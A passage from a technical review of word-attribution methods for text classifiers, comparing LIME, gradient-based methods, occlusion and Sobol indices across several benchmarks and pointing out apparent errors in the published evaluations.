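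LIME's results in this comparison also look suspicious. Random scores would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, but LIME got 0.336 on HateXplain and 0.255 on CoLA, so its rankings ran systematically against the annotations. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken samples carry no signal for judging grammar, which would explain a score near 0.5 but not 0.255. Reversed signs are a likelier cause. Mihaila and colleagues ran the LIME package with default parameters, under which the scores refer to class 1. In the usual coding, class 1 means "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, and the test included no texts from either class. On SST-2, where half the sentences were positive, correct and reversed rankings would roughly cancel out, and LIME got 0.510. If this is what happened, correcting the signs would give LIME 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, ahead of LIME-LLM on both. The comparison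 is therefore weak evidence that deletion causes LIME's poor agreement with people.

LIME-LLM is also untested on texts as long as a full review. Explaining one short text took about 23 seconds and 2,650 tokens of language-model input and output. For a review with 400 distinct words, the linear model would have to estimate 400 weights from 20 rewrites.

### How plausible replacements can hide a word

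Natural replacements have a drawback that deletion does not. Pham and colleagues demonstrated it for Input Marginalization, a method that replaces one word at a time with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by how likely BERT considers each suggestion. If BERT gives the original word a probability of p, the averaged output still contains the original output with weight p. Before the method converts probabilities to log-odds, the difference is

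f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f̄] = (1 − p) · (f(x) − f̄)

where f̄ is the average output for the other suggestions. In a sentence that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.98. The difference for that word cannot exceed 0.02, whatever the classifier does with it. The scores of such words stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues had randomised the classifier's last layer. This is a serious flaw, because a score that survives the destruction of the classifier cannot be describing it. It also affects many words. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49 per cent of the tokens in SST, with an average probability of 0.82 in those cases.

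Deleting the word worked at least as well. The deletion scores agreed better with human annotations on SST (an F1 of 0.534 against 0.519) and changed more when the layer was randomised. Deleting one word from a sentence barely disrupts the classifier, so there was little for natural text to fix.

LIME removes far more words at a time, and Pham and colleagues tested it separately. They kept its random choice of words but filled every gap with BERT's most likely suggestion, using 1,000 samples per sentence. Agreement with human annotations did not improve (F1 was 0.557, against 0.568 for ordinary LIME). They also ran "remove and retrain", a test that deletes the top-scored words from all training and test sentences, trains new classifiers on what is left and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the method's top-scored words were more informative. With no words deleted, accuracy was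 92.62 per cent.

| Words removed | LIME | LIME with BERT's suggestions | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 89.22 |
| 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 87.75 |
| 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 85.62 |

BERT's suggestions improved LIME at every level, and again when the test replaced the top words instead of deleting them. The gain is small compared with the gap between either version and random words. The test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because the retrained classifiers are not the one LIME explained, so it shows which words carry information about sentiment in general. The rise in LIME's column from 20 to 30 per cent is also odd, because removing more evidence should not make classification easier. Perhaps the new classifiers learned to infer the label from the kind of words that were missing.

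The stepping-stone problem should affect this version of LIME too, though less severely, because BERT presumably restores a deleted word less often when half the sentence is gone than when only one word is missing. Whenever BERT does restore a word, LIME records it as absent while the classifier still receives it. If BERT restored "wonderful" in 30 per cent of the copies that had lost it, a true effect of 0.40 would shrink to 0.28. Predictable words would still lose more of their score than surprising ones, for reasons unrelated to the classifier. LIME-LLM's ban on synonyms is a sensible precaution against the same effect.

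### How much two runs of LIME differ on IMDB

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the sampling noise on IMDB reviews, using ELI5's version of LIME and the classifiers BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default of 5,000. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical, the average similarity was 71.5 per cent for the IMDB reviews, which averaged 230 tokens, and 82 and 84 per cent for two collections of much shorter texts. Below about 4,000 samples, even small changes in that number produced clearly different explanations of IMDB reviews. Above that, the differences levelled off.

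These similarities overstate the effect of the number of samples, since two runs with 5,000 samples each would also differ. When LIME was run repeatedly on an unchanged review with 4,500 samples, 82 to 83 per cent of the top five words stayed in the top five, so on average slightly less than one word dropped out. Burger and colleagues do not determine the source of the instability. Since the review and the classifier were fixed, it must be randomness in the sampling or the fitting, but it is unclear why the effect is so large.

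How unstable LIME appears also depends on how researchers measure similarity between explanations. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of similarity between ranked lists. For one pair of explanations, of a short text and a slightly reworded version, a measure that emphasises the top of the list gave a similarity of 0.75, while one based on Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the words, gave 0.10. The Kendall's tau measure is so sensitive that LIME's ordinary noise is enough to make explanations look unstable, so some earlier findings of instability may be exaggerated. The study covers only texts averaging 11 and 29 words, because IMDB would have taken about 125 days of computing. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger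 and Walter, 2025), which examines how small a change to a text is enough to alter its explanation, uses the same short texts.

LIME needs more samples for longer documents. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens and found that explanations from 5,000 samples changed from run to run. Repeatable results needed roughly 50,000 samples, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. The reviews in the smaller movie collection, at 835 tokens, fall between these reports and the IMDB reviews in length, so the default of 5,000 samples is probably too low for them.

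Another repair changes how LIME draws its samples. *GLIME* (2023) points out that when most samples have tiny weights, the penalty on large coefficients dominates the regression and the scores converge slowly. It samples close to the original instead of sampling everywhere and giving distant samples little weight. One version approaches LIME's final scores with far fewer samples. The analysis concerns images, with each region equally likely to be kept or removed. The gain is likely to be smaller for text, because LIME's default text settings leave most samples with substantial weights. It would be large at the kernel width of 0.75 that Mihaila and colleagues report for LIME and describe as the default, although the package's default for text is 25. At 0.75, a 20-word sentence gets a weight of 0.003 after losing one word and almost zero after losing two.

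### Does randomness explain LIME's weak showing?

Of the three problems, randomness causes only the noise. Noise may have lowered LIME's scores in the comparison with Grad-CAM and SIDU-TXT, because deletion and insertion scores also depend on the noisy lower ranks. Running LIME again with ten times as many samples would be an easy test. If its scores barely changed, that would rule out noise as the main cause.

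Broken text alone cannot explain the gap, because SIDU-TXT also relies on masked reviews and it ranked first. Grad-CAM never changes the review, so it should have benefited most if broken text were the main problem, yet it was almost level with LIME on insertion. The deletion test itself blanks out words, which favors methods that describe how the classifier behaves on incomplete reviews.

Jahromi and colleagues may still be partly right to contrast random samples with masks from "meaningful internal model activations". Their CNN detects patterns of five neighbouring words, which LIME often breaks up. By the same calculation as for "not good", five given words all survive in only one copy out of six, or about 31 per cent if the copies count by their default weights. SIDU-TXT's filter-based masks tend to keep neighbouring words together. Its advantage would then come from preserving the groups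 of words that the classifier uses, which a random method could also do. A version of LIME that deleted random runs of five words would still produce random samples of broken text. If it matched SIDU-TXT on the same CNN, neither randomness nor broken text could have been the main reason LIME came last.

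## Two multi-criteria studies with opposite winners

Jahromi and colleagues based their ranking on a single CNN. Two other studies tested attribution methods on several networks and scored them on four or five criteria, but ranked different methods first. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) concluded that gradient-based methods did best on all three architectures they tried. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) ranked LIME first on five transformers, ahead of Grad-CAM and gradient times input, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Much of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured and which gradient methods they included.

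### Five properties on three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the smaller Movie Reviews set, five times each with different random seeds, and explained their decisions on 199 test reviews. They did the same for tweets and for pairs of sentences. On the reviews, BERT reached an F1 of 0.856, the CNN 0.773 and the LSTM 0.567. A classifier that gave every review the same label would get 0.333.

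Besides LIME, gradient saliency and gradient times input, they tested guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that passes only non-negative gradients back through each ReLU. They also tested occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time, and Shapley value sampling, a relative of SHAP that blanks out random combinations of words.

They measured agreement with human rationales by the average precision of each method's ranking, using the scores for the correct label. For faithfulness, they masked the top-scored 10 per cent of tokens in every review, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100, and calculated the classifier's F1 at each step. The area under this curve resembles a deletion score, and lower is again better. It depends on whether the predicted labels are correct, not on the probability of the predicted class, so masking a word has no effect on it unless some label changes.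 The paper's formula subtracts each F1 from the original F1, which would make higher areas better, but the published figures cannot have been calculated that way. The LSTM's F1 can fall by only about 0.23 before it reaches the F1 of always predicting the same label, yet all its areas exceed 35 on a scale of 100.

Of the other three properties, confidence indication is the error of a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's confidence from the difference between a review's scores for the two classes. Rationale consistency measures whether similar internal activations go with similar attribution scores across copies of the same network. Dataset consistency measures this across pairs of reviews in one network. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five properties to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

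| Average of five properties on film reviews | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.604 | 0.572 | 0.233 |
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 0.687 | 0.796 | 0.583 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.432 | 0.662 | 0.481 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.676 | 0.759 | 0.685 |
| Random scores | 0.517 | 0.468 | 0.343 |

Gradient saliency beats LIME on every architecture, and on the LSTM LIME's average even falls below that of random scores. Yet LIME beats random scores there on human agreement (0.089 against 0.079), rationale consistency (0.178 against 0.002) and dataset consistency (0.079 against 0.037). Its low average must therefore come from faithfulness, confidence indication or the rescaling, which Atanasova and colleagues do not describe. If they rescaled each property to run from the worst method to the best, tiny differences may have counted heavily. For example, the confidence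 errors of all the methods on the LSTM lie between 0.060 and 0.070. This LSTM had also learned very little about sentiment, so the methods had little to explain.

### What the averages hide

An average of such different properties cannot show which method is more faithful. The separate results for faithfulness and human agreement are more informative.

| Method | Masking area, BERT | Masking area, CNN | Masking area, LSTM | Human agreement, BERT | Human agreement, CNN | Human agreement, LSTM |
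|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 59.04 | 59.09 | 44.41 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.089 |
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 49.05 | 49.04 | 36.22 | 0.188 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 64.47 | 62.05 | 43.57 | 0.118 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 50.22 | 49.20 | 36.03 | 0.193 | 0.113 | 0.110 |

Gradient saliency has a lower masking area than LIME on all three networks, by 8 to 10 points. But random scores had a masking area of 49.26, so gradient saliency did only about as well as chance on BERT and the CNN. This comparison with chance is rough because the paper gives only one random baseline for all three architectures. The results also varied a lot between the five copies of each network. If we treat the copies as independent runs, the gap between LIME and gradient saliency is about 1.4 standard errors on BERT, 2.2 on the CNN and 5 on the LSTM, so the advantage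 is clearest on the LSTM, which barely worked.

In the masking results, every method that produces signed scores did worse on each architecture than every method that produces unsigned scores. The signed methods are LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and the mean versions of gradient times input and guided backpropagation. The same split appears for the tweets and the sentence pairs. This is unexpected, because a signed ranking masks the evidence for a label first and the evidence against it last, which should overturn correct labels sooner. Even occlusion, which directly measures the effect of removing one word, had an area of 69.00 on BERT, almost 20 points worse than random.

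A mix-up of classes would explain this pattern. If the scores often referred to the wrong class, signed methods would mask the words opposing the correct label first, and the classifier would keep predicting that label for longer, whereas a norm has no sign to reverse. Atanasova and colleagues specify the class for the human-agreement test but not for the masking test, so we can't tell from the paper whether this happened. Whatever the cause, these figures are poor evidence that gradients describe a classifier better than deletions do. Signed gradient times input also uses gradients, but it did worse than LIME on BERT and the CNN and only slightly better on the LSTM.

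Random scores got 0.079 on human agreement. Gradient saliency clearly beat LIME on BERT, while LIME had a small lead on the CNN. Gradient saliency also led on the LSTM, with 0.108, but an LSTM with random, untrained weights gave 0.106, so almost none of this agreement depends on what the network learned. Perhaps gradients in an LSTM tend to be larger near the end of a text, where many reviewers give their verdict. The agreement does depend on training for BERT, since the untrained version gave only 0.078. The BERT figures are probably too low for all methods, because many reviews are too long for BERT and any marked words after the cut-off would count as missed.

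LIME did better on some of the remaining properties. Its dataset consistency was 0.236 on BERT, compared with −0.043 for gradient saliency, and it was also higher on the LSTM. Gradient saliency had higher rationale consistency on BERT, LIME had higher rationale consistency on the LSTM, and the two tied on the CNN. However, random scores, which contain no information about the network, reached a rationale consistency of 0.426 on the CNN, so something else, possibly the length of the reviews, must have affected both the activations and the scores.

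### How much the reduction matters

For gradient times input, Atanasova and colleagues multiplied each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and then took either the mean or the L2 norm of the products. The mean is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks the words in the same order as ordinary gradient times input. The L2 norm of the products is a different, unsigned score. These are the results for the three words in the earlier example of the reductions:

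| Word | Products | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.20, 0.30, −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| film | 0.05, 0.00, −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| overlong | −0.24, −0.10, 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.26 |

"Overlong" ranks last by the mean because it counts against the positive class, but second by the L2 norm because its effect is strong regardless of direction.

On BERT, changing from the mean to the L2 norm raised the five-property average of gradient times input from 0.432 to 0.676, an increase about three times the gap between LIME and gradient saliency. The masking area improved by 14 points, and human agreement rose from 0.118 to 0.193. The choice hardly changed the average for plain gradient saliency (0.671 and 0.687 on BERT), probably because the software took absolute values before averaging.

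Taking the mean changes the order of the words because positive and negative products cancel, and because words with negative totals drop to the bottom. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences, but dividing by a constant cannot change a ranking.

The sign is useful for other purposes, so the L2 norm is not always the better choice. On the CNN, the mean version predicted the classifier's confidence with an error of 0.071, compared with 0.130 for the L2 version. This test uses the difference between the scores for the two classes, and a norm is nearly the same for both. The mean version also agreed slightly better with the annotators on the CNN.

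*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) found a similar effect in language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human agreement for gradient times input was 0.395 with the mean and 0.651 with the L2 norm. Gradient saliency got 0.653 with both reductions, which Zaman and Belinkov attribute to the absolute values it already contains. LIME got 0.407.

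They also devised a test of faithfulness that avoids broken text. A multilingual classifier processes a text and its translation, and a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. Gradient times input reached an average correlation of 0.059 using the mean and 0.720 using the L2 norm, while LIME reached 0.042. But a method could do well by always favouring rare words, whatever the classifier did with them. One method that reports a layer's activations without using the classifier's output came second with the L2 norm, at 0.697. The test therefore seems to reward stable scores more than faithful ones.

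Comprehensiveness, measured by removing the top-scored words, barely distinguished the methods. The mean version of gradient times input scored 0.295, the L2 version 0.315 and LIME 0.297. Zaman and Belinkov attribute the small differences to noise from out-of-distribution text. The choice between mean and L2 has a large, well-documented effect on plausibility, but its effect on faithfulness is much less certain.

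### Five transformers and three experts

Mersha and colleagues fine-tuned five transformers on the set of 50,000 reviews, from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge, which they put at 1.5 billion. They split the reviews at random, so reviews of the same film could end up in both the training and test sets. Besides LIME, Grad-CAM and gradient times input, they tested SHAP, attention weights and layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the words. They do not report the classifiers' accuracy, which layer they used for Grad-CAM, how they reduced gradient times input to one number or how many samples LIME drew.

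In a sister study, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group replaced Grad-CAM and gradient times input with integrated gradients. The figures for the other four methods are identical in both papers, including an apparent misprint of 0.09324 for 0.9324. The sister study therefore adds one method and does not independently confirm LIME's lead. These are the results of both papers for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews:

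| Method | Human agreement (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Contrastivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.9685 | 0.0092 | 0.9895 | 0.5766 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6497 | 0.0367 | −0.9749 | 0.3641 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3133 | 0.3012 | 0.9799 | 0.3942 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3721 | 0.4411 | 0.9629 | 0.3899 |
| Attention weights | 0.0653 | 0.0073 | 0.9999 | 0.0384 |

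For human agreement, three machine-learning experts annotated 100 reviews and ranked the important words. The measure, mean average precision, has the same name as the one Atanasova and colleagues used but is much stricter, because a word counts as correct only if it has the same rank in the expert's list and the explanation's list. In an example from Mersha and colleagues, the two lists contain the same five words and differ only in the order of the last two. The strict score is 0.6, whereas ordinary average precision would be 1. If the first two words were swapped instead, the strict score would be only 0.29.

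LIME's score of 0.9685 is hard to believe under this rule. With lists of five words, a single wrong word in last place lowers the score by 0.2, so an average of 0.9685 over 100 reviews requires a perfect match on at least 85 of them. In the tests by Burger and colleagues on IMDB, repeated runs of LIME on the same review shared only 82 to 83 per cent of their top five words, so two runs could score at most about 0.83 against each other. The classifiers and the version of LIME were different, but this is still a large discrepancy. The experts would also have had to agree closely with one another, and Mersha and colleagues do not report their level of agreement. Perhaps the actual calculation was more lenient than the published formula, or the annotation was not independent of the explanations.

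LIME led on all five classifiers, although its agreement fell to 0.6981 on BERT-base. Mersha and colleagues suggest that LIME matches human reasoning because it concentrates on a few relevant words, while gradients become noisy in large transformers. Their results do not fit the claim about gradients. From TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, agreement rose from 0.0782 to 0.3133 for gradient times input and from 0.1437 to 0.6497 for Grad-CAM.

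### Robustness, consistency and contrastivity

The robustness test makes a small change to a review, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and averages how much the words' scores change. Doubling all of a method's scores would double this number without changing how the method ranks the words. Mersha and colleagues mention no normalisation, so the comparison may mostly reflect the units of the scores. LIME's scores are in units of probability and tend to be small in a long review. The scale of gradient times input depends on whether the gradient is that of the probability or the logit. For a sigmoid classifier that is 95 per cent confident, using the probability gives scores 0.0475 times as large as using the logit. If Mersha and colleagues used the logit, switching to the probability at that confidence would reduce the result for gradient times input from 0.3012 to about 0.014, close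 to LIME's 0.0092, without changing the ranking of the words.

Attention weights illustrate the same problem. If they sum to one over a review of 230 words, even two completely different sets of weights differ by at most 0.009 (2/230) per word on average. A change of 0.0073 could therefore be close to the maximum. Attention scores slightly better on tweets, where much larger changes are possible, so it may well be stable there. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the differences between scores in their consistency tests because some methods produce very small numbers.

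To measure consistency, Mersha and colleagues trained copies of each network from different seeds. For every review, they measured the distance between two copies' attention weights and the distance between their attribution scores, then calculated the rank correlation between the two distances. Attention weights scored 0.9999 on every classifier because the test compares them with themselves. For another method, a high correlation means that its scores tend to differ more between copies when the attention weights differ more. This is evidence of faithfulness only if attention reflects how the network produces its predictions.

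Mersha and colleagues interpret Grad-CAM's −0.9749 as severe inconsistency, but an inconsistent method would have a correlation near zero. A value near −1 means the two measurements have an almost perfect inverse relationship, which suggests a problem with the calculation. The paper's description allows either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity rises as two explanations become more alike, while Euclidean distance falls, so using one for attention and the other for Grad-CAM would reverse the sign.

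Review length could have the same effect. Attention weights become smaller in a longer text because they share a fixed total, while software often scales Grad-CAM's scores to run from 0 to 1, whatever the length. If the typical difference per word is inversely proportional to length for attention and constant for Grad-CAM, then going from 100 words to 400 halves the Euclidean distance for attention and doubles it for Grad-CAM. That would produce a strong negative correlation even if Grad-CAM were perfectly reliable. Length may also explain why such different methods all have correlations above 0.96. A random baseline would have helped check this.

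Contrastivity is meant to show whether a method highlights different words for different classes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), where P and Q are the distributions of importance over the words for the two classes. The formula requires positive numbers that add up to one, but LIME and gradient times input can give negative scores. For a two-class classifier, LIME's scores for "negative" are its scores for "positive" with the signs reversed. Taking absolute values makes the two distributions identical, so the divergence is 0. Keeping only the positive scores leaves no word in both distributions, so the divergence is infinite. LIME's 0.5766 must therefore come from some other conversion, which Mersha and colleagues do not describe. Attention weights do not depend on the class being explained, so their contrastivity should be exactly 0, but it ranges from 0.0384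 to 0.1546 on the reviews. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest contrastivity on DeBERTa-xlarge, at 0.9371, but its human agreement there was only 0.1984.

Mersha and colleagues subtracted robustness from 1, then combined the four measures with equal weights. Their published totals do not always follow from their figures. For DeBERTa-xlarge, the formula gives LIME 0.881, gradient times input 0.597 and Grad-CAM 0.251, but the paper reports 0.861, 0.706 and 0.697. If Grad-CAM's consistency had the same size but were positive, its total would be 0.738, above gradient times input. LIME would still be first, but its lead over Grad-CAM would shrink from 0.63 to 0.14.

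### Why the winners differ

Mersha and colleagues ran no deletion, insertion or masking test, so their ranking mainly concerns plausibility and stability and does not contradict the earlier masking results. Human agreement is the closest point of comparison, but the two groups measured it with different reviews, annotators and scoring rules.

The 2025 study also left out gradient saliency, whose L2-norm version had the highest average on film reviews for BERT and the CNN in the 2020 study. The closest method it tested was gradient times input. In the 2020 study, LIME beat the signed version of that method on BERT, by 0.604 to 0.432 on average and by 0.127 to 0.118 on human agreement. If Mersha and colleagues also used the signed version, the two studies agree that LIME does better than gradient times input on transformers. However, their sample heatmap for gradient times input uses only shades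 of red, which suggests unsigned scores.

The choice of words to score probably also favoured LIME in the later study. Atanasova and colleagues compared the ranking of every word in a long review with the highlighted passages, and LIME's lower ranks are largely noise in texts of that length. The experts in the 2025 study ranked only the most important words, and the reviews in the larger collection are usually much shorter, so the noise in LIME's lower ranks would have mattered far less.

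## Deletion tests on IMDB that favour different methods

Mersha and colleagues did not test how deleting the top-scored words changes a prediction. Other researchers did so on IMDB, and their results conflict too. On Jahromi and colleagues' CNN, Grad-CAM had a better deletion score than LIME. Three other benchmarks do not include Grad-CAM in their text experiments. LIME narrowly beats a gradient-based method in one and clearly loses in another. The third omits LIME, but in it other perturbation-based methods beat every gradient-based method tested.

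### Three benchmarks on the same reviews

In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) replaced removed words with spaces. They don't say which classifier they used or how many reviews their scores are based on, although their sample review contains word pieces of the kind BERT uses.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) ran a deletion test on BERT, which classified 92 per cent of test reviews correctly, and a bidirectional LSTM, which classified 89 per cent correctly. The test removed up to 20 words from each of 1,000 IMDB texts, starting with the highest-scored. The formula for the paper's masks sets removed words to zero, and the deletion test presumably does the same.

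In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM and a transformer on IMDB. Their definition of removal allows noise, a baseline value or linear interpolation, but their listed settings for text do not include which one they used.

The table shows the deletion scores, for which lower is better. A dash means that the benchmark did not test the method.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Reviews | Removed words become | LIME | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | Occlusion |
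|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodria and colleagues | not named | not stated | spaces | 0.599 | – | 0.622 | – |
| *Look at the Variance!* | BERT | 1,000 | presumably zeros | – | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.531 |
| *Look at the Variance!* | LSTM | 1,000 | presumably zeros | – | 0.541 | 0.529 | 0.440 |
| Guo and colleagues | LSTM | not stated | not stated | 0.551 | 0.255 | – | 0.169 |
| Guo and colleagues | transformer | not stated | not stated | 0.638 | 0.363 | – | 0.210 |

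Scores are comparable only within a row, because the classifiers differ and one benchmark stops after 20 words. Occlusion has the lowest score in every row that includes it.

LIME's lead in the oldest benchmark is small. Bodria and colleagues print two sets of scores side by side. According to the caption, the left set is for insertion, as in their image results. On that reading, LIME beats gradient times input by 0.648 to 0.620 on insertion, where higher is better, and by 0.599 to 0.622 on deletion, where lower is better. If the order were reversed, LIME would trail on both. The scores vary widely between reviews, with spreads of 0.16 to 0.21. If the test used 100 reviews, as the image tests did, and the two methods' scores varied independently, each lead is about one standard error.

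The insertion and deletion scores together allow a rough comparison with a random ranking. Inserting words in some order produces the same partial texts as deleting them in the opposite order, so a random ranking has the same expected score on both tests if they use the same replacement for missing words. LIME's insertion score is 0.049 higher than its deletion score. For gradient times input the difference is −0.002, about what a random ranking would give. Bodria and colleagues call the performance of all the methods they tested on text very poor, and say that removing a single word barely changes what a sentence means. Their benchmark is weak evidence for LIME over gradient times input, and it has no result for plain gradient saliency.

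### When the test and the method ask the same question

Occlusion does well partly because the test measures what occlusion computes. Its score for a word is m(x) − m(x without the word), which is exactly the comprehensiveness of an explanation that selects only that word. If the test replaces words in the same way, no other method can produce a larger drop at the first step. If the effects of the words simply add up, occlusion also gives the lowest possible probability at every later step. Its ranking can be worse than another only when words interact, for instance when a reviewer states the verdict twice.

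The deletion test is not independent evidence that perturbation-based methods describe the classifier better, because those methods already measure what the test measures, which is how the prediction changes when words are removed. This does not make the result wrong, since removing words is probably the right way to find out which words a prediction depends on.

The method that *Look at the Variance!* introduces also perturbs the text. It masks random sets of words and calculates a Sobol index for each word, a quantity from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

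S_T = E[variance of f when only this word varies] / total variance of f

f is the classifier's output, and E is the average over different settings of the other words. The index covers the word's own effect and all its interactions with other words. It is never negative, so a second version attaches the sign of the word's occlusion score. On BERT, the unsigned version scored 0.662 and the signed one 0.598, compared with 0.682 for the best gradient-based methods. On the LSTM, the scores were 0.523, 0.461 and 0.529, respectively.

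Much of the Sobol method's advantage comes from giving its scores a sign. Adding the sign improved the result by 0.064 on BERT and 0.062 on the LSTM, while the unsigned version beat the best gradient-based method by only 0.020 and 0.006. The benchmark uses the norm of the gradient in both gradient saliency and gradient times input, so neither has the sign of the usual dot product. Unsigned rankings place strong words that oppose the prediction near the top, and deleting those words raises the predicted probability. A signed gradient times input might have done considerably better. But missing signs may not explain the whole gap, because integrated gradients normally has a sign and scored 0.689 on BERT, the worst result of all.

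The number of words a method removes at a time also affects its score. On BERT, the signed Sobol method scored 0.598 with masks that removed half of the words, 0.553 with a tenth removed, and 0.527 with a twentieth removed, slightly better than occlusion's 0.531. The test removes at most 20 words, less than a tenth of a 230-token IMDB review, so it favours methods that remove few words at a time. LIME deletes about half of the words on average, so at its default settings it would probably score worse than occlusion on this test. A narrower bandwidth might help, but would make its word scores noisier.

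In the same benchmark, occlusion did worse than a random ranking on the image network ResNet50V2, with a deletion score of 0.350 against 0.235. Integrated gradients scored 0.123 and Grad-CAM 0.141. Covering one small patch rarely hides an object, so measuring each patch separately reveals little about the effect of removing many together. The text result therefore holds for a short sequence of deletions in reviews where single words carry much of the sentiment, and does not establish a general advantage of perturbation over gradients.

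### Ten samples for LIME

Guo and colleagues ranked nine methods on ten criteria, and LIME had the worst average rank on both IMDB classifiers, at 7.7 on the LSTM and 6.8 on the transformer. Gradient saliency averaged 5.2 and 5.9. But they gave LIME only ten samples per review. Their inputs were 500 tokens long for the LSTM and 200 for the transformer, so LIME had to estimate hundreds of coefficients from ten outputs, and most of its token ranking must be arbitrary. The comparison supports using a gradient when only ten queries are possible, but it is not evidence against LIME with 5,000 samples.

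Four of the ten criteria also use the same curve, the predicted probability as the top-scored words are removed, so a poor deletion result counts against a method four times in the average. One of the four is the deletion score. Another, region perturbation, averages the fall in probability, so it is roughly the original probability minus the deletion score. On the LSTM, the two add up to about 0.96 for every method. A third criterion expresses the curve as a ratio to the original probability, and a fourth uses the part of it before the prediction changes significantly.

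On insertion, by contrast, LIME did better than gradient saliency, by 0.890 to 0.835 on the LSTM and by 0.817 to 0.770 on the transformer. Only Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also had just ten samples, scored higher. On deletion, LIME and Kernel SHAP were the worst methods on both classifiers. With so few samples, their rankings may have been partly random, which could explain why they led one test and came last on the other. In a long review that repeats its verdict, adding scattered words can quickly restore the prediction, while removing scattered words leaves plenty of evidence behind. If so, a high insertion score would be weak evidence that a method found the decisive words.

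DeepFaith, a network that learns to produce explanations, ranked first. Guo and colleagues used the ten criteria to select the explanations it learned from, then judged it by the same criteria. Its ranking confirms that a network can be trained to do well on these tests, which is different from describing the classifier.

LIME has a much easier task on short texts. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) used excerpts from SST-2, not full IMDB reviews. It explained BERT's predictions on 152 excerpts averaging 7.39 words and RoBERTa's on 164 averaging 8.88. Padding replaced the removed words. Eight words allow only 256 combinations of present and absent words, so LIME's usual 5,000 samples would cover practically all of them. Shapley values did best on the faithfulness measures and LIME came second, ahead of gradient times input and integrated gradients.

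Lu and Ma show the SST-2 results only as a chart, but they give exact figures for newsgroup posts of about 24 words. With BERT as the classifier, comprehensiveness was 0.887 for Shapley values, 0.688 for LIME, 0.268 for gradient times input and 0.216 for integrated gradients. These differences agree with the pattern on film reviews.

They also asked GPT-4 which words mattered, giving it the text and the label but no access to the classifier. Its choices scored 0.585, more than twice the score of either gradient-based method. Evidently, a method can do well on a faithfulness test by guessing which words any competent classifier would use. This result counts against the two gradient-based methods, which did worse despite having access to the network. It also means that a high score does not prove that a method has detected anything particular to this classifier, such as a mistaken association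 between black-and-white photography and praise.

### What the replacement does to the ranking

The choice of replacement can change which ranking is correct. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero. If the test instead inserts a token with embedding r, the matching estimate for a word with embedding e and gradient g is

g · (e − r) = g · e − g · r

The second term differs from word to word because g does. In the earlier three-word example, suppose the replacement has the embedding (−0.4, 0.4, −1.0):

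| Word | Estimate for replacement by zeros | Estimate for replacement by the token |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| overlong | −0.30 | 0.04 |

"Film" moves from near zero to first place, although neither the review nor the classifier has changed. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, so a test that substitutes a mask token partly measures something the method did not estimate. LIME and occlusion can avoid this mismatch by using the same replacement as the test. Standard LIME removes words entirely, so it has the same problem when the test inserts zeros or a token.

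It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Lu and Ma found similar results for BERT, and the same results for RoBERTa, whether they deleted words or replaced them with padding. But their texts were very short, and they compared only these two kinds of removal. In a long review, deleting words also shifts the remaining ones to new positions and can bring in text that was previously beyond BERT's input limit.

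### Confidence in what is left

Deletion tests assume that the predicted probability falls when the evidence is removed. For *ERASER* and similar benchmarks to work, this must hold for fragments as well as for nearly complete texts, but it does not always. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that, on all three tasks tested, inputs could often be cut to one or two words without changing the model's prediction, and the models stayed about as confident as they had been on the full input. People often could not see how the remaining words supported the answer.

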